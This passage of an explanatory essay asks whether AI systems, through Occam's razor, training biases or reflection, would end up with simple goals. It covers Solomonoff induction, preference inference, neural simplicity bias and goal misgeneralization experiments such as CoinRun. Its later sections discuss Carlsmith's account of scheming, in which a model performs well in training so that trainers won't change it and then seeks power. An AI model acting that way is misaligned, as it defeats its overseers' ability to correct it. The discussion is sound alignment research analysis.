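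Häggström discusses a more concrete example from Bostrom. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert as much matter as it could into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggests a compromise if we could choose its values instead: it would convert the rest of the accessible universe, with its hundred billion or so galaxies, but leave us the Milky Way.

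Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a society with access to superintelligent advice would come to hold the correct moral views and act on them. They mainly discuss people, but their argument also applies to machines that start with different values. They distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Alice may want to help the poor and also believe that this is best, but she would go on helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and change her plans when she finds out what that is. Convergence on the truth would change people's behaviour only if they were motivated in the second way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people are. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken.

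They don't find today's moral agreement very reassuring. People with different values agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost everything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer would both fund hospitals. But their aims may diverge as technology lets them pursue their values further. The first might eventually aim for endless, undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which would appall the second.

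In their main argument, they consider moral realism and anti-realism separately. If realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as very strange, since nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. If externalism is also true, people could learn this morality and ignore it. If internalism is true, learning it would change what they want, so they might prefer not to learn it, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. A paperclip maker would have the same reason to stay ignorant, provided it could tell in advance which inquiries were dangerous. But an agent that needs to know a great deal about the world and the people in it may not be able to avoid moral philosophy altogether.

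If realism is false, there is no correct view to converge on, though people might still come to agree as each corrects their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would, because removing factual errors and contradictions leaves too many questions open. Even two convinced hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best to produce, out of an enormous range that includes kinds nobody has ever had. They would also have to agree on how to correct their values, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how much to give the simplicity of a moral theory.

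## What Occam's razor says about goals, and what it does not

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this kind of judgement than any scientist. Whether this means it would also prefer simple goals, and perhaps end up with the simplest one, depends on why simplicity is a good guide in science.

The medieval philosopher William of Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Occam's razor now refers to a family of rules that count simplicity in a theory's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, elegance (having few and concise principles) and parsimony (postulating few kinds of thing). People also find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points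 out, that is no reason to think them true.

A better reason is that a theory that claims less has fewer ways to be wrong. Suppose a detective finds the gardener's footprints under a broken window. "The gardener was involved" is more likely to be true than "the gardener and the cook were both involved", because the second claim can't be true unless the first is. John Stuart Mill defended the razor in this way. The encyclopedia calls his version a "razor of silence", because a detective who follows it leaves open whether the cook was involved. Mill's version doesn't support concluding that the cook was not involved, since that is an extra claim and could also be wrong.

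Another reason is overfitting. Suppose a student hangs weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms from a spring, and it stretches by 2.1, 3.9 and 6.1 centimetres. The rule "2 centimetres per kilogram" misses each measurement by a millimetre. A quadratic curve passes through all three points, but it predicts 8.7 centimetres for 4 kilograms, where the rule predicts 8. If the rule is right and the one-millimetre differences are measurement errors, the curve has fitted those errors and will predict badly. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a formula that uses a model's fit to the old data and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how well it will predict new data.

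One of these reasons can hold without the other. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often *less* probable, as in the spring example. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a straight line" is a stronger claim than "the law is some quadratic curve". The straight line may still predict better. But both reasons are about getting the facts right.

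### A formula for the razor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed a way to turn the razor into mathematics. In a simplified form, the weight of a hypothesis $h$ after some data $D$ is

$$w(h \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(h)} \times P(D \mid h)$$

Here $L(h)$ is the description length of the hypothesis in bits, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability it gives to the data. The first factor comes from imagining programs written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 20-bit program a 1 in 1,048,576 chance. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, traces the method partly to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. The method keeps longer hypotheses too, but gives them less weight.

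Suppose a lamp flashes red or green. One hypothesis is that each flash is random, with equal chances of the two colours, and another is that the lamp repeats the pattern red, red, green forever. Let the first take 10 bits to describe and the second 20. The random hypothesis then starts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times ahead. Now the lamp starts flashing and follows the pattern. The random hypothesis gives each flash a probability of ½, while the pattern gives it a probability of 1, so each flash halves the lead:

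$$\frac{w(\text{random})}{w(\text{pattern})} = 1024 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

After ten flashes the two are equally probable, and after twenty the pattern is 1,024 times as probable as the other. A single flash of the wrong colour would then rule the pattern out.

It is less clear that simplicity makes the method work. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that a predictor which averages many hypotheses loses only a limited amount of accuracy if it starts by giving the most weight to the wrong one. A predictor's error can be measured by adding 1 bit for every observation it gave a probability of ½, 2 bits for every ¼, and so on. If a hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻²⁰, the average's total error can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 20 bits, even over a billion observations. This holds whether or not the starting weights favour short hypotheses. The method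 is reliable because every computable hypothesis starts with some weight above zero, and Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity adds anything to this explanation.

The razor gets a little more support from the fact that the weights given to hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. Since there are infinitely many hypotheses, anyone who gives all of them some weight must give most of the very long ones very little. But this doesn't settle which of any two particular hypotheses should get more weight.

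### Why the formula does not rank final goals

The hypothesis "Boracay has more than a quadrillion grains of sand" makes some survey results more likely than others, so a survey can count for or against it. The goal "Count the grains of sand on Boracay" doesn't assign probabilities to observations, so the second factor of the formula is undefined for it.

One could leave that factor out and rank goals by length alone, but the ranking would no longer work like scientific reasoning, because no observation could change it. Ten flashes of a lamp were enough to wipe out a lead of 1,024 to 1, but a short goal would keep its lead whatever happened, and the goal ranked first might be "do nothing". The usual reasons for preferring simplicity don't apply either. A goal isn't a claim, so a short goal doesn't have fewer ways to be wrong, and it makes no predictions, so a long goal can't overfit.

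The ranking also wouldn't give an agent a reason to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maker notices that "fill this memory chip with 1s" has a shorter description than its own goal. Like Häggström's machine that considered protecting ecosystems, it would judge the change by the number of paperclips, and would refuse unless it also valued having a short goal for its own sake. A machine could have that preference, but it would be another final goal, and the machine couldn't have got it from the razor. A scientist's preference for simple theories, by contrast, is mostly instrumental, so she would give it up if complicated theories started to predict better.

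Simplicity could affect an agent's goals without the agent choosing it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes networks that are biased towards simple functions, and a training process with such a bias might produce more machines with simple goals. But those machines would have simple goals because of how engineers made them, and a more intelligent machine would have no extra reason to simplify its goals. An agent might also look for a shorter statement of the goals it already has, which is different from replacing them with simpler ones.

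### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language used. Suppose the lamp's pattern takes 20 bits to describe in one programming language, but a second language has a 5-bit instruction for it. If random flashing takes 10 bits in both, the pattern starts out 1,024 times less probable than random flashing in the first language and 32 times more probable in the second.

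The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. Let $K_A(x)$ and $K_B(x)$ be the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ in two general-purpose languages. Then

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

where $c$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. The reason is that anyone with a program in one language can turn it into a program in the other by adding a translator, which has a fixed length. If the translators take 200 bits, the languages never disagree about a length by more than 200 bits. That hardly matters for an object that takes a billion bits to describe. For the lamp it guarantees nothing, because a difference of 200 bits can change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. And there is no upper limit on $c$, since someone could always invent an odder language that takes longer to translate.

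Enough evidence can make up for a poor choice of language when the task is only to predict. If a sequence follows a computable rule, Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of wrong predictions, and changing the language alters that limit only by a constant. An agent that has to act is worse off because its choices affect what evidence it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a poor choice of language can make AIXI, the idealized agent that plans with Solomonoff's weighting, act very badly.

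Their construction works for any computable way of behaving, such as sitting still. They design a language in which one unpleasant hypothesis is very short. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent sits still, but an agent that ever moves gets no further reward. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the unpleasant hypothesis starts with 100 times the weight of all the normal hypotheses combined. While the agent sits still, the unpleasant and normal hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds remain 100 to 1 however long it waits. If it moves, it has at most a 1 in 101 chance of getting any reward, so its expected reward from moving is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore sit still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if it could get nearly 1 by moving.

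Leike and Hutter estimate that normal programs need to be only about seven bits longer in this language than in the original. They also describe a language in which an AIXI with a limited lifespan assigns equal value to all its possible actions. Because the designer of a language can favour any behaviour, however foolish, AIXI can come close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If testers instead choose the language used in the measure, they can give nearly the highest possible score to an agent that does nothing.

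No engineer would use such a language by accident, and Leike and Hutter call both of theirs unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a language natural. One proposal allows only languages that have a short translator to some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that somebody then has to choose the reference language. Making the agent explore more helps with bad priors, though exploration can be dangerous.

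Another problem is that no real machine can compute Solomonoff's weights. Sterkenburg gives an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method could learn every computable pattern. For any computable method, we can build a sequence by always adding the symbol to which the method gives a lower probability (or either symbol, if the probabilities are equal). The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns to predict it. Real machines therefore have to use approximations, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different approximations don't always converge on the same predictions.

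For goals, the choice of language would matter even more, because any goal is the simplest one in a language that has a one-bit word for it. Two forecasters who start with different languages can watch the lamp until their predictions agree, but no observation would settle a disagreement between two agents who rank goals by length.

### Working out what someone else wants

The razor does apply to beliefs about means. If paperclip machinery keeps jamming, an agent that wants to make paperclips should suspect thick wire before sabotage by suppliers, and so should an agent that wants to stop production. The razor also applies to beliefs about what *other* agents want. "Maya wants to lose weight" is an ordinary hypothesis because it predicts that she will turn down cake. This matters for AI because many researchers hope to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. These machines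 would need to allow for people often failing to do what is best for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether the machine could use simplicity to identify which acts are mistakes. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills and biases. The machine has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

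Suppose somebody offers Maya a biscuit every morning and every evening. She refuses in the morning, when she is fresh, and eats in the evening, when she is tired. Most of us would say that she wants to avoid biscuits and that her willpower fails when she is tired. But at least four other explanations fit exactly the same behaviour:

| Explanation | Refuse in the morning | Eat in the morning | Refuse in the evening | Eat in the evening | How she chooses |
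|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Best option when fresh, worst when tired |
| No desires | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always the best option |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always the worst option |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Worst option when fresh, best when tired |

According to the last explanation, Maya hates refusing biscuits. She refuses them by mistake every morning and gets what she wants only in the evening. A machine that believed this would try to help her by bringing biscuits at breakfast.

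More observation won't help to choose between the five explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all five give that data a probability of 1. The choice therefore depends on description length. The explanations in the middle three rows are always among the shortest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. If the most compact way to predict Maya is to simulate a tired dieter, the second explanation can include that simulation as her "routine" and add that she wants nothing. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign in front of both parts.

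The sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They argue that it has to specify a great many facts about when people go wrong and by how much. In one study, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements may change over time. If these details added even 100 bits, the sensible explanation would start with about 10³⁰ times less weight than the degenerate ones.

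These results hold only for reasonable languages, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation as a single symbol. The result that the sensible explanation ties with its mirror image needs the fewest assumptions. It is also the most worrying, because a machine that can't tell what people want from what they hate can't safely help anyone.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, for example that someone who complains of being tempted is describing a weakness. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare the situation to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Engineers could give a machine such assumptions, and a few might be enough. But more intelligence wouldn't supply them, and two superintelligences with different normative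 assumptions could watch Maya all her life and disagree about what she wants.

### Simplicity in ethics

The razor might also affect an agent's goals indirectly. If moral theories are true or false, an agent that wants to do what is right has to decide which theory to believe, and it might give weight to simplicity as it would in physics. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead argues for this by comparing our moral intuitions about particular cases to noisy data, and a moral theory to a curve drawn through them. The noisier the data, the more one should rely on one's prior beliefs. If those favour simple theories, someone who distrusts her intuitions should be willing to accept a simple theory that contradicts several of them.

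Suppose one theory is 20 bits shorter than another, which gives it prior odds of about a million to one, but it conflicts with five intuitions that the longer theory explains. If each intuition has a 90% chance of being right, each conflict divides those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Five conflicts divide them by 9⁵ = 59,049, which still leaves the shorter theory favoured by about 18 to 1. If each intuition has a 99% chance of being right, each conflict divides the odds by 99, and the longer theory is favoured by about 9,000 to 1. A superintelligence might well judge the reliability of our intuitions better than we do, but this would push it towards simple theories only if it found the intuitions less reliable than we thought.

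The example assumes that shorter moral theories are more likely to be true, which is open to doubt. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) examines four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical science. He finds that none extends naturally to physicalism (the view that everything is physical) or nominalism (the view that there are no abstract objects such as numbers), two philosophical theories that people often defend as parsimonious. He concludes that postulating fewer things is usually no evidence for a philosophical theory.

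Ethics looks like a similar case. Hedonists think that only pleasure makes a life go well, and pluralists think that other things do too, perhaps knowledge and friendship. The hedonist's list is shorter. But both sides accept that pleasure is good, and the hedonist adds that nothing else is. This is like declaring the cook innocent, when the detective could have stayed silent about him, so the hedonist can't claim to have fewer ways to be wrong. The blog post *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021) raises another difficulty. Nobody thinks that hedonists should expect the world to contain fewer pleasures just to keep the number of valuable things down. If only new *kinds* of thing count against a theory, pluralists can reply that both sides already accept the property of being good for someone, and pluralists merely think more things have it.

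The risk of overfitting is a better argument for simplicity in ethics, since a theory with an exception for every awkward case may only reflect our prejudices. But physicists can test a theory against new measurements, while moral philosophers usually have only more intuitions. If those intuitions all share a bias, a theory that predicts them well will have the same bias.

The most common objection to simple theories is that they leave out most of what people care about. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a Golem Genie that has enormous power but no common sense, and that will enforce any moral theory you give it throughout the universe. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it will painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may find it easiest to rewire people to want only to lie quietly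 on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm take our horror at these results as a sign that human values are more complex than the theories.

They also cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This shows that people are poor judges of their own reasons, but a simple preference could be as hard to identify by introspection as a complicated one. The neuroscience is more relevant. At least two processes in the brain assign value to actions, one based on habit and the other on planning, and the value of an option can depend on details such as where a person is looking or whether she thinks she owns it.

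But all of this is evidence about what humans want. It is a strong reason not to give a powerful machine a one-line moral theory, whatever the truth about morality. It doesn't refute someone who thinks that a simple theory is true and that our horror is another unreliable intuition. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves think our values might turn out simpler if we knew more and could choose our own desires. They wonder whether someone who could choose would still want regular doses of ice cream.

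## Whether training favours simple goals

Occam's razor gives an agent no reason to replace the goal it already has with a simpler one. But engineers usually build a modern AI system by training a neural network, rather than by writing in a goal. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the network's results. If this procedure tends to arrive at simple programs, it might produce agents with simple goals even though no agent preferred them.

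### How researchers measure the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in its final form in 2025, Mingard and colleagues looked for a bias towards simple functions in very small tasks. The network answered 0 or 1 to each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible rows of seven 0s or 1s. A function here is a complete list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They estimated how complicated each list was with a measure based on file compression, so a list that alternates between 0 and 1 counts as simple because it compresses to almost nothing, and a patternless list counts as complicated because it hardly compresses at all.

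Before any training, they set a network's parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact simple functions came up again and again, because far more settings of the parameters produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halved a function's probability:

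$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the estimated description length of the function $f$. The number of functions of a given description length about doubles with each extra bit. A particular 30-bit function is 1,024 times less likely than a particular 20-bit one, but there are about 1,024 times as many 30-bit functions, so a random network is about as likely to compute some 30-bit function as some 20-bit one.

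The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than that when the correct function was simple.

To check that the bias explained this success, Mingard and colleagues weakened it. In one type of network, choosing the initial parameters from a wider range makes complicated functions more common. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that wasn't enough to outweigh the far greater number of complicated functions. For example, if each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2^0.9 instead of 2, the 120-bit functions together would be 2^(0.1 × 100) = 1,024 times as likely as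 the 20-bit functions together. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple targets, and training couldn't make up for it. Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets. Networks that learned to classify images of handwritten digits and everyday objects followed a similar pattern.

These experiments are good evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps networks to learn. But they used plain networks that sorted inputs into categories, and none of these was an agent with a goal. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress of systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training procedure adds.

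### From simple functions to simple goals

An agent's function covers what it knows and how it plans as well as what it wants, so a very complicated network could have a very simple goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested comparing possible agents by adding the lengths of the goal, the world model and the planning machinery, in a sum like Taylor's. If all the candidates know the same things and plan in the same way, only the length of the goal differs, so a bias towards short programs becomes a bias towards short goals.

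Joe Carlsmith examines this argument because of what it might imply about *scheming*. A schemer, in his sense, does well in training so that its trainers won't change it, and hopes this will help it or other AIs gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training that favours simplicity could select the simplest of them. An agent that really wants to be honest and helpful needs those particular goals, which may be more complex.

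Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts, each as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took up a single parameter would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

It wouldn't save even that much, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty to imitate it. The saving therefore depends on how many extra parameters it takes to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both concepts doesn't obviously need more machinery to pursue it. If we picture the network's concepts as a numbered list, specifying a goal takes only an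 entry number. A list of 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) needs entry numbers of at most 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most 50 parameters, or a twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing, that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other work that earns reward, and 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly matter for that. But if goals followed the law that Mingard and colleagues found for functions, each extra bit of complexity would halve a goal's probability, and a goal simpler by 50 bits would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works like this, and the experiments with 128 inputs don't test whether it does.

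Even if it did, we couldn't conclude that trained agents would have short goals. Among goals that earn the same reward, a particular 10-bit goal would be 2⁴⁰ times as likely as a particular 50-bit one, but there could be 2⁴⁰ times as many 50-bit goals. The two factors would then cancel, and short goals wouldn't dominate, just as simple functions didn't dominate the random networks.

A much stronger bias towards simplicity would have strange results. If "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal for a network that understood physics, training should produce agents that want hydrogen, even if their trainers only ever rewarded them for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks a stray goal would more probably be connected with training, such as wanting gold things for all time. Perhaps whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the network to pursue, but that would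 make the intended goal simpler as well. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, for example to decide whether to play along. That might require more machinery and cancel the savings from a simpler goal.

Hubinger's sum also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from its abilities. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls such an agent "clean" and contrasts it with a "messy" one, whose goals are mixed up with its habits and skills. He imagines two men of similar ability applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would affect how he handled the animals however hard he tried. If trained networks resemble Bob, it may make little sense to ask how many bits the goal takes up by itself.

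### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting schemers rests on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Many goals could lead an agent to scheme and earn high reward, but only a few fairly specific ones would lead it to earn high reward without scheming. Training that produces a high-reward agent will therefore probably produce a schemer, the argument goes. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which says only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we find a reason why training would avoid it.

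In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting those that begin with zeros) and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 problems therefore has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Counting would lead us to expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on new ones, but it learned to add.

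Networks can represent functions that generalise badly, but ordinary training reliably avoids them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks were often similar to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A post called *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.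 If you choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose its midpoint at random from inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within half the radius of the centre, which is a quarter of the area. The probability of getting a particular kind of goal at random likewise depends on how the goal is chosen.

One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a count of settings should lead us to expect networks to generalize. Mingard and colleagues' hundred million random networks amount to such a count, and it did help predict what training would find. This is a good reply to the claim that counting is always useless. But it also means that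 someone who counts goals has to say how many parameter settings correspond to each, and nobody in the debate offers a reliable way to do that.

Carlsmith's own reply is that counting is meant only for cases where we know nothing better. Suppose we know only that a man ate out on Saturday, in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is reasonable to guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he played golf one afternoon last week. Counting would have misled us about that afternoon, because the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, but our guess about his dinner is still reasonable.

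The comparison slightly understates the problem with the counting argument, because a man's taste in food may have nothing to do with his hobbies, whereas the same training process that avoids overfitting would also have to produce the schemer. Carlsmith accepts that the success of training could be evidence against schemers, but he says this requires an explanation of what property training favours and why schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which may instead favour schemers.

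Belrose and Pope think simplicity arguments fail for the same reason as counting arguments. They say a network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training examples, such as always answering zero, so the preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. Carlsmith objects that such a network isn't simple as a whole, because it would have to treat the 992 training problems one way and all others in another. He is right, and his point also counts against arguments that consider only the length of a schemer's goal.

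Belrose and Pope suggest that training disfavours schemers because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer wants the same thing before and after it escapes. So the disagreement is partly about whether the bias applies to the agent's behaviour, which changes abruptly, or to its goal, which doesn't. Belrose and Pope think a goal is only our way of summarizing behaviour. They put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is very confident, since their objections mostly remove reasons to expect schemers without showing that training avoids them.

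Belrose and Pope support their view of goals by discussing a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small black dots, and most small black dots in a pond are flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two a frog is after. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only selected for frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is fair as long as the pond stays the same, but an AI system may encounter conditions different from those in which it was trained.

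### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 experiment in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated a reward from its usual location in the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end.

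Once the agent played well, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes such cases from misspecification, where the trainers reward the wrong thing.

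A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a similarly trained agent with a program that only moved and jumped to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and the program got it in 55.50% without looking for it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

"Go right" sounds simpler than "find the coin and go to it", and Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn such substitute goals partly because these goals rely on simpler features. But they didn't measure the length of either goal, and what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour isn't simpler than shape by any ordinary standard, so this network must have had its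 own tendency to rely on colour.

In a third test, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze learned to go to that corner. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese scattered over a small area around the corner, the agents still relied on location, although it no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was. An easy substitute for the intended goal can therefore survive some contrary evidence in the training data.

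But when just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places, the CoinRun agent became much better at seeking the coin wherever it was. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could then find coins anywhere in it. Another reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that success wasn't guaranteed, because countless bizarre rules would also fit the ordinary levels and the 2% of unusual ones. Seeking the coin was presumably simpler than those rules. If so, the bias towards simplicity that may have made the first agent learn to "go right" also made later agents learn the intended goal, once the training levels ruled out "go right".

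*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training in which revealing levels are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, so training for a high average does little to correct it. The paper proposes training on *regret* instead, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. The agent's regret in that one level is as large as it can be, so a method that minimizes the worst regret will concentrate on it. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the highest possible average reward and still have the wrong goal, but not if its worst regret is close to the lowest possible. In tests on simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always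 find the best policy.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and language models chose which potions to learn to make in a game. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose potions with two ingredients over potions with four more often than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about as often as people. But potions with fewer ingredients are also easier to make. A student who picks an easy essay topic may want a good mark just as much as one who picks a hard topic, so we can learn little about final goals from these choices.

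### Would abler systems end up with the same goal?

The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured doesn't seem to depend on how capable a network is. Their small networks behaved much like idealized networks of infinite width, and they concluded that size was "not an important factor" in why networks generalize at all. Greater capability might even reduce the advantage of simple goals, if Carlsmith is right that a network needs little extra to represent a goal once it has the concept. A more capable network has more concepts, including complicated ones that a weaker network would have to learn before it could have goals based on them.

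Intelligence could also weaken the effect of reward on goals. The post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that a capable enough system that knows it is in training will try to get the maximum reward whatever its goal, to avoid being changed by its trainers. A system that wants paperclips and one that wants to help people would then behave identically in training, so rewards couldn't favour either goal. The post allows that a bias towards shorter goals may remain, but suggests that even the random numbers used to start training might change which goal the system ends up with.

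This argument depends on the system caring about what happens after training and on goals being separable from abilities. A system like Bob on the factory farm would be detectable because it would do the job slightly worse. Training must also be able to produce such a system. Gradient descent makes only small changes, and Carlsmith doubts that a tiny adjustment to a man's brain could turn him from mostly wanting to spend time with his family to being devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule out such a shift in neural networks, because small changes across so many parameters can have surprising results.

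Even a strong bias towards simplicity wouldn't make all systems alike. Mingard and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same examples from 1,000 random starting points, and the networks learned many different functions. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) can also change what kind of solution a network finds, and engineers still choose training methods largely by trial and error.

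Systems with similar training may well end up with similar goals. Langosco and colleagues ran each experiment several times with different random starting points, and the agents consistently made the same mistake. But they had all trained on the same kind of level. If the coin had always been at the left end, with the character starting at the right, the agents would presumably have learned to run left, an opposite goal that is just as simple.

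## Whether an agent that reflects would simplify its own goals

Training gives an agent its first goals, but a capable agent could think about those goals and revise them, as people do. A student may begin by believing that she should keep promises, tell the truth and look after her friends, and later decide that all three matter only because they make people's lives go better. If she then aims only at making lives go better, she has become a utilitarian and replaced three narrow values with one broad one.

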